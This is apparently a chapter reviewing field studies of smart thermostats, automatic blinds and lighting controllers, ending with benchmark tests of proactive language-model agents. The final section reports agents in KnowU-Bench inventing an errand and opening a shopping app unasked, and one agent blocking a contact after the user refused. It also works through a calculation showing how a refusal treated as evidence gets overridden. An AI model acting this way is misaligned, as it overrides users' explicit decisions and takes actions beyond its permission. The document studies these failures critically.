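Early estimates of the savings from automation were high. Lu, Sookoor and colleagues (2010) put sensors in eight homes and calculated that an algorithm that switched off the heating and cooling when people were out or asleep would save 28% on average, but nobody had to live with the algorithm's decisions. Kamin Whitehouse, a member of that team, later helped to develop ThermoCoach, which only makes suggestions. "We don't want to make a smarter thermostat," he says in Mather (2015), *Researchers aim for smarter people, not smarter thermostats*.

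ThermoCoach uses motion sensors and Bluetooth tags to estimate how likely a home is to be occupied at each time of day. After about six weeks, it emails the household its current schedule and three alternatives. The alternatives keep the household's usual temperatures but add *setbacks*, periods when the system heats or cools less because people tend to be out. The email lists expected savings of 5%, 7% and 10%, and warns that comfort will barely change with the first alternative, may decrease slightly with the second and will decrease with the third. The household can activate an alternative with one click, edit it first or ignore the email.

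In *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?*, Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues describe a 12-week trial in the summer of 2014, when the homes needed cooling. Every home received a Nest thermostat. One group programmed it by hand, another used Auto-Schedule and Auto-Away, and the third programmed it by hand and received ThermoCoach's suggestions in August. Using the same thermostat in all three groups was sensible because it meant that hardware differences could not explain the results.

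The ThermoCoach group used 4.7% less energy than the group that programmed their thermostats by hand and 12.4% less than the group with Nest's automation. Pisharoty (2014) reports similar results for cost in *ThermoCoach*, a master's thesis on the energy results. Compared with the schedules people programmed themselves, ThermoCoach cut costs by 5%, while Nest's learned schedules raised them by 7%.

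Pisharoty's study covered 39 homes, so each group was small. The ThermoCoach group had 13. If one of 13 homes with equal energy use doubled its use, the group's average would rise by almost 8%, more than the extra energy use attributed to the Nest. The trial also tested software that Nest soon replaced. Nest Labs' *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014) announced a redesigned version that November and reported cooling savings of 23.1% from a simulation.

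The evidence that suggestions changed people's schedules is stronger. Of the 36 homes that completed the interviews, 15 kept the same temperature day and night at the start. All six of these that received suggestions adopted a setback, and none of the other nine did. If suggestions made no difference and any six of the 15 homes were equally likely to change, the chance of this result would be 1 in 5,005.

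Evidence from these homes also suggests that Auto-Schedule may have struggled because people's settings did not always show what temperatures they would accept. A household that leaves the cooling at 75 °F (24 °C) all week provides no evidence that 80 °F would be acceptable while everyone is at work. ThermoCoach had measured when people were out and could ask them about what it had not measured. One participant, Jim (all names are pseudonyms), had grown up with the mistaken belief that a constant temperature was the most efficient. A system that learned only from his behaviour would have kept the temperature constant.

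Eight of the 13 households adopted a suggested schedule. This response is far better than in the British heating study, where people opened fewer than 2% of the notifications. ThermoCoach asked once, about a whole routine, and offered a finished answer. The other five households declined, and their reasons show what occupancy sensors miss:

- Laura kept the house at 79 °F (26 °C) during the day for her rabbits, and the system proposed 87 °F (31 °C) because no person was at home.
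- Emma refused a warmer bedroom because she was already having hot flushes.
- Two people were too busy, one of whom did not remember the email.

An automatic system working from the same sensors would have made the first two changes without asking. Even people who agreed to a change could regret it. Nora noticed that her fish looked unhappy, and Patrick's wife came home to a house that was too warm. Both households then edited the schedule.

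Liz agreed to a ThermoCoach schedule labelled with a saving and a comfort level, without realising how warm its setback of 83 °F (28 °C) was. She kept turning the temperature down when she saw 83 °F on the thermostat, but it did not occur to her that the schedule was the cause. At the final interview she still thought that the schedule suited her. ThermoCoach did not learn from overrides, so her corrections never changed the schedule. A Nest that learned from repeated adjustments might have fixed the problem within days.

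Liz proposed an email that would point out that she kept overriding the schedule and suggest a better one. This combines the strengths of both approaches, since the system would use repeated overrides to decide when to ask and her answer to decide what to change. *Reef* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2017) explored another extension, in which the thermostat suggests setpoints as well as schedules.

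### Two randomised experiments in California

*The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with 1,385 volunteer households. Recruiters signed up homeowners at shopping centres, markets and festivals. About half, chosen at random, were eligible for a free Honeywell smart thermostat with professional installation, and the rest kept their existing thermostats. Meters recorded electricity use hourly and gas use daily from July 2012 to December 2013.

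These thermostats were programmable. People entered a schedule for each day of the week and could change the temperature from a phone. The device learned only how the house responded to heating and cooling, not what people wanted. The experiments therefore show what happens when a thermostat starts with a plan that people have stated, which is roughly what a learning thermostat is meant to infer from their behaviour. They cannot show how well a thermostat makes that inference.

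Installers fitted the thermostat in 73% of the homes assigned to receive one. Some households changed their minds, and some had incompatible equipment. Comparing only the successful installations with the control group would have been misleading, because people who go ahead may differ from those who don't. Brandon and colleagues instead used the random assignment itself. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

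effect of having the thermostat = difference between the assigned groups / share of homes that got it

A difference of 1% between the groups would imply an effect of 1 / 0.73, or about 1.4%, in the homes with the thermostat. This assumes that the offer alone did not change anyone's energy use.

The thermostats had no detectable effect on energy use. Electricity use was 0.09% lower and gas use 1.70% higher than without them. The standard errors imply 95% ranges from a saving of 3.9% to an increase of 3.7% for electricity, and from a saving of 2.2% to an increase of 5.6% for gas. Engineering estimates for these homes had predicted savings of 1.3% on electricity and 4.0% on gas. Only the electricity prediction falls within its range, and Brandon and colleagues say one of their estimates rules out that prediction too.

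The researchers also looked for savings at particular hours, days and weather conditions, and found almost none. The main exception was 18 days when the electricity company asked its customers to use less. On those days, homes with the thermostat used 4.0% less electricity. Remote control may help people save when they have a specific reason to.

### How much the overrides explain

Brandon and colleagues also had a log of nearly four million events from 372 of the new thermostats. People had programmed them quickly and sensibly. The average setpoint was 64 °F (18 °C) for heating and 79 °F (26 °C) for cooling, and both use less energy than the settings the US Department of Energy recommends. But people changed the current setting by hand about 1.7 times a day, usually to a warmer one in winter and a cooler one in summer.

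Brandon and colleagues call these changes overrides, although they replaced settings that somebody in the household had programmed. The thermostat did not infer preferences, so none of the overrides corrected a mistaken inference, and the figure is a useful baseline for judging learning thermostats. If people override their own schedule almost twice a day, a learning thermostat that they override once a day is not necessarily inferring their preferences badly.

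Some overrides were not corrections. A few households programmed about 55 °F (13 °C) for the day, which in effect turned the heating off, and then turned it up at varying times in the afternoon or evening. This was probably a practical way to handle leaving at a fixed time and returning at an unpredictable one.

According to Brandon and colleagues, the engineering predictions failed because they depended on people leaving efficient schedules alone. In the northern of the two experiments, households that scheduled more temperature changes than the median used about 8% less gas than the control group. Households in the top 10% for overriding their schedules used about 32% more.

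These comparisons are not randomised, because people sorted themselves into the groups by how they used the thermostat. Someone in a draughty house may both override the thermostat often and burn a lot of gas. Brandon and colleagues warn against a causal reading, and another of their results supports the warning. Households without a log, some of which had declined the thermostat or could not have it installed, used about 12% more gas than the control group. A thermostat cannot have raised gas use in homes that never had one, so some of these gaps probably reflect differences between the households.

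The log also covers only the new thermostats. People in the control group presumably turned up their old ones when they felt cold, but nobody recorded how often. A household that programs 64 °F and turns the heating up to 68 °F for the evening still uses less gas than one that keeps 68 °F all day. The overrides therefore explain why people saved less than their schedules implied, but not fully why they saved nothing compared with their neighbours.

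### Average savings in heat-pump homes

A pilot in Washington State had a more favourable result with a thermostat that does learn. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal electricity supplier, and a local utility gave free Nest thermostats to 176 homes with heat pumps. Kelsven, Weber and Urbatsch (2016), in *Nest Learning Thermostat Pilot Program Savings Assessment*, compared electricity bills before and after installation using three statistical models. The average annual saving was 745, 841 or 955 kWh, depending on the model, or roughly 4% of a home's total electricity use in each case.

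The same saving is larger as a share of heating and cooling alone, at about 12% according to Kelsven and colleagues. The choice of denominator matters when comparing trials with advertising. Google's *Save Energy and Live Comfortably with Nest Thermostat Savings* gives average savings of 12% on heating bills and 15% on cooling bills, which may be compatible with a much smaller percentage fall in a household's total bill.

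The change in energy use varied widely between homes. Adjusted for weather, one home's use rose by 5,682 kWh in the year after installation, while another's fell by 9,506 kWh. In a quarter of the homes, use rose by at least 327 kWh. Much of this variation may have nothing to do with the thermostat, since people have children, buy appliances and change jobs. One household's bill is therefore poor evidence of whether its thermostat works.

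The comparison group was also weak. It began with 62 homes, but the main model could use only 40. Their electricity use fell by an average of 262 kWh without a Nest, but the 95% range was from an increase of 710 kWh to a fall of 1,234 kWh. Kelsven and colleagues subtracted the 262 kWh anyway and acknowledged the problem. The true correction could easily have removed most of the saving or increased it.

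### Why the trials disagree

The California experiments and the Bonneville pilot differed in almost everything that could affect the result.

| | California | Bonneville |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Programmable, with remote control | Nest, with Auto-Schedule and Auto-Away |
| Comparison | Random assignment, about 690 control homes | Before and after, with 40 to 53 other homes in two of the models |
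| Equipment | Mostly gas heating, with central air conditioning | Heat pumps with electric backup heating |
| Finding | No detectable saving | About 4% of total electricity |

Limiting the heat pumps' backup heating offers a simpler explanation for the savings than learning does. The backup elements work like a large electric fire and use much more power than the heat pump to produce the same heat. In about a third of the Bonneville homes, the backup had been coming on at the start of an ordinary heating cycle, when the heat pump should have worked alone. Installers set each Nest to limit the backup, and homes that kept this setting tended to save more. Whether people left Auto-Away on had no clear relation to their savings.

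In *A Look Inside the Eye on the Wall*, Kelsven and Weber looked more closely at eight homes with meters on the heating equipment. The average heat-pump cycle lengthened from about 14 minutes to 30, apparently because the Nest let the temperature drift further from the setpoint before switching the heating on or off. The total temperature range grew from about 0.3 °F to 1.1 °F. Longer cycles waste less energy on starting up. Running times fell in all eight homes, including some that became warmer on average. However, the researchers had only a few weeks of readings from before the change, and the weather was milder afterwards.

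A fixed controller with the same settings could limit the backup heat and run longer cycles without learning what occupants want. Energy Trust of Oregon found a similar saving of 781 kWh, or 4.7%, in another pilot that put Nests in heat-pump homes. That makes the Bonneville figure more believable as an estimate for such homes, but it does not show how much of the saving came from learning and how much from better equipment control.

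Climate is a less convincing explanation. Turning down the heating in an empty house saves more energy when it is cold outside, so savings should be larger in Washington than in California. But Brandon and colleagues found no significant gas saving even on the coldest fifth of days in their sample. Those days were presumably milder than a cold spell in Washington, so climate may still have contributed.

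Equipment cannot explain everything either. *Northwest Smart Thermostat Research Study* (Gage, Koliner and Shaban, 2021) analysed about 1,000 thermostats from four manufacturers, mostly in homes with gas furnaces. The comparison group was people who installed one later. Gas use fell by 43 therms a year, or 5%, with a 95% range of roughly 0.4% to 10%. Electricity use in the gas-heated homes rose by 2.4%. A true saving of 1% or 2% would fit both this study's gas result and the California one, although the two seem to conflict.

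Gage and colleagues also show that other events can easily outweigh a saving of this size. Many people had bought an electric car, renovated their home or replaced their heating system around the time they installed the thermostat. In homes that gained an occupant, the savings disappeared. The researchers excluded households with such changes from the main analysis, which they could do only because they had asked about them.

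Utilities had hoped to estimate savings from the thermostats' own data, such as how long the heating ran compared with how long it would have run at the household's comfort temperature. These measures barely predicted the savings on people's bills. One likely reason is that a thermostat's log starts on the day of installation, so it doesn't show how people heated their home before. A household that had always turned the heating off at night looks efficient in the log even though it has saved nothing.

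### When an override costs energy

For a utility that subsidises thermostats to reduce demand, an override that uses more energy defeats the purpose. Brandon and colleagues similarly compare overriding an efficient schedule to not taking prescribed medicine. This comparison assumes that people signed up to save energy, but they also buy heating to be warm.

Someone who raises the temperature by two degrees on a cold evening might spend an extra 40p on gas but value the warmth at £1. The override leaves them 60p better off, so a thermostat that made it easy has helped them, but a trial that measured only energy would record a loss. A thermostat could also leave gas use unchanged while moving the heat to hours when people wanted it more. That would be consistent with the results of the California experiments, which measured energy and not comfort.

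The same households had programmed the lower temperature, which makes their overrides hard to interpret. They may have meant to save money and given in when they felt cold, as hyperbolic discounting predicts. Or they may have made a reasonable guess about an average evening and overridden the schedule on an unusually cold one. The first explanation gives some support to the original schedule, and the second to the override. One way to distinguish them would be to ask people a day later, once they were warm and knew the cost.

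Bonneville asked people about their comfort, which is harder to measure than gas use. Of the 78 who answered, 61% said that their home was more comfortable with the Nest and 8% said that it was less so. In another pilot, which used software to adjust people's schedules, Energy Trust of Oregon didn't ask participants about comfort but estimated it from earlier surveys and the share of people who opted out. By that measure, Liz would have counted as comfortable even while she was turning down the temperature by hand.

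The choice of measure can also affect what a system learns. When someone in the California experiments overrode the schedule, the thermostat offered to make the change permanent only if it saved energy. This nudge is defensible in a device that people program themselves. But a learning thermostat with the same rule would count the evenings when people turned the heating down as evidence of their preferences and ignore the evenings when they turned it up, so it would eventually infer that they like a colder house than they do.

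## Recorded overrides in offices

People forget most of the small corrections they make, but a building's control system can record every one, along with what the system had done beforehand. The record does not include people's reasons, but these are easier to infer in a private office, where usually only one person works and that person does not pay the energy bill. At home, an override might also reflect concern about cost or another person's wishes.

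### Forty offices with automatic blinds

Meerbeek, te Kulve and colleagues (2014), in *Building automation and perceived control*, recorded how people in 40 Dutch offices used motorised exterior blinds over five months. The blinds moved automatically, but occupants could override them or switch the automatic mode off. The log contains 3,433 adjustments, an average of 0.86 per office per day. Occupants made 73.6% of them. In most offices, they switched the automatic mode off permanently.

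The 73.6% is the share of adjustments made by occupants, not an override rate. Once the automatic mode is off, the occupant makes every adjustment in that office, including those that correct nothing. If 25 of the 40 offices had it off throughout and all 40 moved their blinds equally often, those 25 would account for 62.5% of all adjustments, and people in the other 15 would have made only about 30% of the movements in their own offices. Someone who switches the automation off also stops producing overrides, so the log contains the least evidence about the people who disliked it most. The number of offices that gave up the automatic mode is therefore better evidence of dissatisfaction than the share of adjustments made by occupants.

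The weather predicted people's adjustments only weakly. They lowered the blinds more when it was sunnier, but the correlation was 0.354, so sunshine accounted for about an eighth of the variation. A controller that used only weather data would have missed most of what led people to move their blinds.

Meerbeek and colleagues also asked participants for their reasons. Of those who answered, 70% used the blinds to reduce glare and only 5% mentioned heat, according to Lolli, Nocente and colleagues (2019) in *Automatic vs Manual Control Strategy for Window Blinds and Ceiling Lights*. Most participants had switched off the automatic mode because it did not work as they wanted.

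However, people who used the manual mode rated their comfort slightly lower than people who kept the automatic one. Giving up the automation may have made them less comfortable. Or they may have had sunnier desks or been harder to please, which would explain both their lower ratings and their decision to switch it off. Meerbeek and colleagues did not assign the modes at random, so the ratings cannot show which explanation is right.

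### When an override teaches the system nothing

These blinds followed rules and did not learn, so an override changed only the blind's position. Suppose a rule lowers the blinds in strong sun and resumes half an hour after any override, as in two later experiments. An occupant who likes the view raises them at one o'clock. At half past one the sun is still strong, and the blinds come down again. If the sun stays strong until four, she has to raise them six times, and do the same on the next sunny day.

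If the blinds make one welcome movement on each of the other four days of the week, the automation saves her four presses but requires six. She is better off without it, even though it was right on four days out of five. One press turns the automatic mode off, and it stays off. She then loses the four welcome movements too, just as the Arizona developer lost Auto-Away's good decisions when he turned it off. A system that learned from her first few overrides might have kept the welcome movements.

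Meerbeek's group then estimated how this affects energy use. *Impact of blinds usage on energy consumption* reports a simulation based on the recorded behaviour of four types of blinds user, one automatic and three manual. Heating and cooling used an average of 871 watt-hours a day for the automatic users and 2,573 for the manual ones, almost three times as much. The paper gives the unit as watts per day, which presumably means watt-hours. The comparison leaves out electric lighting, which people may need more of when the blinds are down.

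One remedy is to explain the blinds' movements without changing them. Meerbeek, de Bakker and colleagues (2016), in *Automated blinds with light feedback to increase occupant satisfaction and energy saving*, tested an interface that signalled the blinds' status and next movement. In two experiments with 72 people in total, those who had the interface were more satisfied, made fewer corrections after automatic movements and followed the system's suggestions more often. The window was virtual, so participants had no real glare or heat to avoid.

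The fall in corrections is a problem for systems that learn from overrides. If people object less because they understand why a blind moved, the controller will treat the drop as an improvement in its predictions of what they want. Conversely, a noisy motor or a blind that moves without warning can lead to more overrides, which the controller will treat as prediction errors.

### Learning from a light switch

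A light switch gives a controller clearer evidence than a blind does, because it has only two positions and people use it often. Nagy, Gunay and colleagues (2023), in *Ten questions concerning occupant-centric control and operations*, distinguish *active* preference learning, in which the system asks people, from *passive* learning, in which it watches how they use controls. In their example of passive learning, an office system records the light level and every use of the switch, then takes the level at which the occupant uses the switch least as the preferred one. This again assumes that people correct light they dislike.

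Nagy, Yong and colleagues (2015), in *Occupant centered lighting control for comfort and energy efficient building operation*, tested a lighting controller in ten offices for six weeks. They assumed that each occupant is unique but behaves consistently. The controller calculated setpoints for each office from statistics on when the room was occupied and how the occupant used the lights, and kept revising them. For instance, if one person usually switched the light on when the level at the desk fell below 200 lux and another at 400 lux, their offices would end up with different thresholds.

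The controller used 37.9% less energy than a standard automatic setting and 73.2% less than a worst case. If the worst case uses 100 units, the standard setting uses about 43 and the adaptive controller uses 26.8. Ordinary automation therefore provides about 57 of the 73 units saved, and personal setpoints provide the other 16 or so. The controller also relies on each person's preferences being consistent, so it can't find a single threshold for someone who wants bright light for paperwork and dim light for a screen.

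Park, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *LightLearn*, used reinforcement learning in five offices for eight weeks. The offices were the researchers' own, so the occupants, like Mozer, had unusually good reasons to be patient. UT Austin's *Presentation on LightLearn at the International Building Physics Conference IBPC* describes a version for one office. The controller recorded the light level, the switch position and the occupant's presence, which it detected from the Bluetooth signal of a phone or wearable device.

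During a training phase, it built a model of how the occupant and the room behave. It then used *value iteration*, which repeatedly calculates how good each situation is until the answers settle:

V(s) = the larger, over on and off, of [ r + γ × expected V(next s) ]

*s* is the situation, such as "occupied, dim, light off"; *r* is the immediate reward for switching the light on or off; and γ sets the weight of later rewards. Once the values settle, the controller's policy is to take the better action in each situation. If the occupant had switched the light on in nine out of ten dim mornings during training, the model would predict the same behavior on later dim mornings. With a reward that counts both comfort and energy, the controller would turn the light on in a dim room and leave it off in a brighter one.

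A controller that watches occupants before it starts acting has an advantage over Mozer's house, which learned while it was already controlling the lights. The controller's training data show what people do without help, so it cannot mistake their tolerance of its own settings for a preference. But it can learn only about situations that occurred during training. If someone switches the light on every morning out of habit, the data won't show whether daylight would have been enough.

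Participants reported that the lighting was slightly better than before. Park and colleagues compared LightLearn with control by timetable and by occupancy, and concluded that only LightLearn balanced comfort and energy use. According to UT Austin, the lights were on for less time than with motion sensors, and Park put the additional energy saving at about 21%. Motion sensors waste energy by waiting before they switch the lights off, and they sometimes switch them off while someone is sitting very still. Some of LightLearn's advantage may therefore come from detecting people better rather than from learning their preferences.

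A controller can learn from corrections only as often as people make them. Occupants of the 40 Dutch offices adjusted their blinds about 0.63 times a day, which gives about 19 examples per office in six working weeks. If those are spread over sunny and cloudy days, mornings and afternoons, each situation has only a few. Occupancy data build up much faster because sensors record all day, which may be why both lighting controllers relied on presence as well as the switch.

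### Automatic, manual and overridable control

Lolli and colleagues compared automatic and manual control in two identical test rooms in Trondheim, Norway. Eleven people did their ordinary office work there over 19 days. In the automatic room, a computer ran the blinds and ceiling lights, and occupants could not override it. In the manual room, occupants controlled them with wall switches. The rooms' average temperatures differed by only 0.2 °C.

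| | Automatic | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time people rated the light "just right" | 67% | 81% |
| Share of time "slightly bright" | 22% | 3% |
| Share of time "slightly dark" | 9% | 15% |
| Average light on the desk | 1,578 lux | 1,120 lux |
| Time with ceiling lights on | 2,389 minutes | 1,148 minutes |
| Electricity for ceiling lights | 8.6 kWh | 3.4 kWh |
| Blind changes people wanted but could not make | 28 | 2 |

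The automatic room did worse than the manual room on both comfort and electricity. At the lamps' nominal 180 watts, 2,389 minutes of lighting would use 7.2 kWh, so the reported gap in electricity use may be slightly too large, but the automatic room still used about twice as much. People in the manual room tolerated a darker desk and saved electricity without being told to.

The computer's rule was also poor. It lowered the blind only when light on the desk exceeded 3,000 lux, because in early tests a threshold of 2,000 lux had made the room so dark that the ceiling lights came on. Most of the 28 unmet wishes were to close the blind further, and Lolli and colleagues suggest reconsidering the threshold. The study also had only 11 people, some of whom used just one of the rooms, so a few strong preferences could have shifted the averages.

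Researchers from Delft and Cambridge tested automatic blinds that occupants could override in an open-plan office in northern Italy. *Semi-automated vs manually controlled dynamic facades* (Luna-Navarro, Lori and colleagues, 2023) followed 11 people through 17 days of automatic control, 17 of manual control and another 17 of automatic control. The automatic system tilted the slats when the sun was in people's field of view and its radiation exceeded 250 watts per square metre. After an override, the system paused for 30 minutes.

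People were generally more satisfied with the automatic blinds, especially near the windows. At the desks closest to the glass, the temperature exceeded 27 °C for 12 hours in the first automatic period and 19 hours in the second, but for 73 hours in the manual period. With manual control, people closed the slats only once they were suffering from glare, and by then the sun had warmed the room. The automatic system could act earlier because it measured the radiation and used the sun's position.

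More surprisingly, people were also more satisfied with their personal control when the blinds were automatic, even though manual blinds gave them at least as much control. These ratings correlated with satisfaction with temperature and daylight, so people may partly have been rating those conditions rather than their control over them.

The participants' average satisfaction with the automation was slightly below the middle of the scale, and they were evenly divided on whether it was disruptive. They reported more discomfort from lack of daylight and view during the automatic periods, and they wanted the blinds to react faster. The weather changed between periods, and because of the pandemic, different people were in the office in different weeks.

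An earlier experiment shows how much an override count can depend on the equipment. Luna-Navarro, Hunt and Overend (2022), in *Dynamic façades*, had ten people each spend three days in a test office in Cambridge. They had manual blinds on one day and automatic blinds that they could override on the other two. The automatic blinds hung inside the room on one of those two days. On the other, they hung between layers of glass and moved so quietly that people did not notice them.

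The control rule on automatic days was the same for both types of blinds. People overrode it 32 times with the indoor blinds to get more daylight or view, but only nine times in total, for all reasons, with the enclosed blinds. The enclosed blinds' quieter motor probably helped, but their glass also let in more light, and their tests always came last, in autumn. A controller that learned only from the overrides would have learned a different rule for each group of days.

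On the manual day, people hardly touched the blinds. Each morning, the researchers lowered them and set the slats horizontal, and they stayed that way for more than 90% of the working day. The position that people corrected least was the one the researchers had chosen. Occupants could easily reach one pair of switches from the desk but had to stand up to reach the other, and they adjusted the blinds controlled by the second pair slightly less often.

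*Interface design for lighting and shading controls*, a more recent laboratory experiment with 20 people, supports this point about reach. How easily people could reach a control was the strongest predictor of their satisfaction with it, followed by how easy it was to use. Participants expected to prefer simple analogue switches, but after trying the alternatives they tended to favour digital ones that gave them more information.

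### Bad decisions or lost control

These results fit two explanations. People may override or switch off automation because it makes bad decisions, in which case better learning should solve the problem. Or they may want to control their surroundings even when the decisions are good. Guillemin took the first view in a thesis at the Swiss university EPFL. He argued that users often reject automatic controls mainly because designers neglect them, and he developed a system for blinds, lighting and heating that adapts to users' wishes over the long term.

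The direction of the corrections suggests that people mostly objected to losing daylight and the view, rather than to losing control as such. Lolli and colleagues cite a study by Reinhart and Voss in which people accepted blinds that rose automatically but reversed 88% of the automatic movements that lowered them to block the sun. In the Cambridge experiment, too, people were happier when the indoor blinds rose than when they came down. If the loss of control were the main problem, we would expect people to resent both movements.

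Some of these movements had a purpose other than satisfying the occupant. The Cambridge rule lowered the blinds to stop the room overheating, and the researchers told participants that it was meant to save energy. A system can correctly predict that someone wants the view and still lower the blind because the system's owner wants a smaller cooling bill. Learning what occupants want would reduce such overrides only if the controller also gave those wishes more weight.

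Other findings favour the second explanation. In the Dutch offices, most people gave up automation even though those who kept it were slightly more comfortable. According to Luna-Navarro, Hunt and Overend, users of the automatic mode there were more satisfied with their environment but felt less in control. In the later experiments with signalling blinds, giving people information about the movements also reduced corrections.

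In Trondheim, people in the automatic room found the light brighter than people in the manual room did, although their desks received slightly less of it while the ceiling lights were on (an average of 928 lux, compared with 997). On a scale from −2 (too dark) to 2 (too bright), their average rating was 0.21, compared with −0.14 in the manual room. Lolli and colleagues attribute the difference to control over the lights. But people in the manual room also chose when to have the lights on, presumably when they felt they needed them. The automatic lights could come on at the wrong moment and still produce the same average light level.

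Losing control may also make people notice discomfort they would otherwise ignore. *Our Inherent Desire for Control* (2017) compared an office where people could operate the window and shading with a fully automated one. People were more satisfied with manual control, and those in the automated office became more aware of their surroundings. People might therefore rate an automatic system's decisions lower than the same decisions made by a person.

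Lolli and colleagues report that in a survey of a Zurich office building by Nagy's group, 80% of respondents considered control over lighting important and 90% wanted to be able to override the automatic system. These answers do not show whether people value control for its own sake or only want protection against the occasional bad decision. Only people who want that protection and nothing more would stop using the override if the system became reliable enough.

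Recent field tests do little to separate these motives. *An empirical study on energy usage and occupant comfort of occupant-centric control*, by Zhang, Su and colleagues, reports a 129-day test with 69 volunteers of a system designed to save energy without making occupants less comfortable. Achieving both goals would not by itself show whether people accepted the system for its good decisions or for any control it left them. BrainBox AI's *Comfort speaks in more than one way* describes a field test that learned preferences from thermostat adjustments with "no loss of occupant control". The company's chief technology officer is one of the researchers. Because occupants kept control while the system learned, its success would also fit either explanation.

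Such field tests are still rare. *Current trends and future directions for addressing multi-domain occupant demands* (Martinez-Alcaraz, de la Barra and colleagues, 2026) reviews 43 studies of systems that deal with at least two of heat, light, air quality and noise. Only 11 had tested control based on occupants' needs in real buildings. Most of the 14 studies that involved real occupants took place in single-person offices. *Towards Occupant-Centered Automated Façades* (de la Barra Luegmayer, 2026) also includes a survey of office workers in Spain and the Netherlands about what they would like to automate. The survey recorded stated preferences without measuring the conditions in people's offices, which de la Barra Luegmayer lists among its limits.

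A direct test would keep the blind and light settings the same and vary only who controls them. One person would operate the blinds and lights by hand while a computer copied every movement in an identical room next door, where the occupant could not intervene. Because people want different things, each participant would also have to spend a day with a replay of their own choices from an earlier day with similar weather. If they rated the replay as highly as the day they controlled, better predictions would probably be enough to satisfy them. If they rated it lower, even a controller that had learned their habits perfectly would still need to let them override it.

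## Tests of AI agents that act before they are asked

The automatic blinds in those offices could only move up and down or tilt. A proactive agent built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, can do far more. It also starts with general knowledge about how people live, so it can guess a need from very little history, whereas Mozer's lights had to learn each room from his corrections. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a half-finished shopping list and a text message from a roommate saying they are out of soap. An agent that reads both can add soap to the list even if it has never seen anyone in that home buy soap.

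General knowledge might also have prevented some earlier mistakes. A language model with information about the rabbits in one ThermoCoach home could probably have identified that they cope badly with heat.

Such an agent can also work across many devices and accounts. If a thermostat gets a household's preferences wrong, a room becomes too cold and someone can turn the heat back up. An agent with access to messages, contacts and shopping apps can delete things, send messages or make purchases. Mozer limited his house to tasks where errors are trivial to undo, a safeguard that an agent with this much access lacks.

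Much of the research on language models in the home starts with a request. *ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reviews agents that interpret requests and coordinate household devices to fulfil them, and classes these agents as reactive. Smart-home benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing systems) that begin with an instruction also don't test unasked action. If the instruction is to make the living room cosy, the benchmark can measure whether the agent chooses suitable lighting, but not whether it should have adjusted the lights without being asked. Tests of unasked action mostly use phones, calendars and household objects rather than heating.

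### How a test without an instruction works

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *KnowU-Bench*, test agents on a simulated Android phone with 23 apps. In 64 of the 192 tasks, the agent receives no specific request and has to decide for itself whether to do anything. Each of these tasks follows the same steps:

1. The researchers write a profile of an imaginary person, including habits and preferences, and use a language model to generate a log of what that person has done. The agent sees the log but not the profile.
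2. They set the phone to a particular time, place and state, which may or may not call for action.
3. The agent acts, asks for permission or stays silent.
4. If the agent asks, another language model plays the person and accepts or refuses, using the profile.
5. Software checks what the agent did and what state it left the phone in.

The imaginary people are a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother. Each situation occurs once for each of them, so the right decision depends on whose phone it is. The grandmother usually checks the Beijing weather at home in the morning, so an agent that does nothing at 8:10 makes the wrong decision for her, though doing nothing could be correct for someone without that habit.

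This design avoids the identification problem found in real logs. The researchers invented the person's preferences, so they can count mistaken inferences exactly. But they also generated the log from the profile, and people checked it for consistency, so the behaviour probably follows from the preferences more neatly than it would in a real home, where a host might turn down the heating to suit a guest.

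### Scores on KnowU-Bench

The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model completed, for five of the 11 models tested. The number before the slash is for easy tasks, and the number after it is for hard ones. A vague request might be "order lunch for me today", which requires the agent to work out the person's tastes.

| Model | Clear instruction | Vague request | No request |
|---|---|---|---|
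| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.4 / 70.8 | 44.2 / 44.2 | 84.4 / 53.1 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 100.0 / 62.5 | 32.6 / 27.9 | 62.5 / 62.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.4 / 66.7 | 34.9 / 20.9 | 50.0 / 38.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 83.3 / 20.8 | 25.6 / 2.3 | 68.8 / 56.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.3 / 12.5 | 9.3 / 0.0 | 65.6 / 65.6 |

These models date from early 2026, and newer ones have replaced the leading ones, so the scores do not show what the best agents can do now. The more informative pattern is that Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, completed 42 of the 64 tasks without being asked, almost as many as Claude's 44, although it was far worse at following instructions.

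One likely reason is that doing nothing is often correct, so an agent can get a respectable total score even if it rarely helps. Chen and colleagues also scored how often agents acted when they should have and how often they correctly stayed silent. The larger Qwen model stayed silent in 73.7% of the cases that called for silence but acted in only 31.8% of those that called for action.

Claude failed 20 of the 64 tasks. The researchers sorted these failures by hand, and their percentages work out to 12 unwarranted actions, four missed opportunities, three problems operating the phone and one action after a refusal. With vague requests, Claude's most common failure was not asking enough questions. In one such task, a user asked the agent to remove clothes they disliked from a shopping cart, but the log didn't show which ones. The agent kept browsing the cart instead of asking.

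### An invented errand and an ignored refusal

In one of the unwarranted actions, the agent inferred that the person wanted to shop, though nothing in the log or on the phone suggested it. It opened a shopping app without asking and went as far as the person's account page. A thermostat can make the same kind of mistake, but only after someone turns a dial, whereas a language model can come up with a plausible need from general knowledge alone.

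The failure after a refusal began with a text message to the developer: "Hi, this is Bob, my new number". The agent asked whether it should act, and the simulated developer said no. The agent then decided the message was spam and blocked Bob's number. Blocking a sender was not always wrong. In another task, an agent blocked the sender of a suspicious message and reported it as spam, and this counted as a success.

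The agent misjudged the message, and it also acted after the person had refused. More evidence about the developer's habits might have corrected the misjudgement, but it would not have given the agent permission. The agent didn't need to infer whether it had permission, because it had just asked.

An agent can make this mistake even when its reasoning about preferences is sound. Suppose it is 97% sure that someone wants a lamp on, asks anyway and gets a refusal. It assumes that people who want the lamp on say no by accident 10% of the time, while people who don't want it on say no 95% of the time. The probability that the person wants the lamp on is then:

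(0.97 × 0.10) / (0.97 × 0.10 + 0.03 × 0.95) = 0.77

With the penalties from the earlier act-or-ask example, the system switches on a lamp when this probability exceeds 0.67, so it would switch on the lamp that the person had just refused. The calculation includes the refusal as one more piece of evidence, although the person meant it as a decision.

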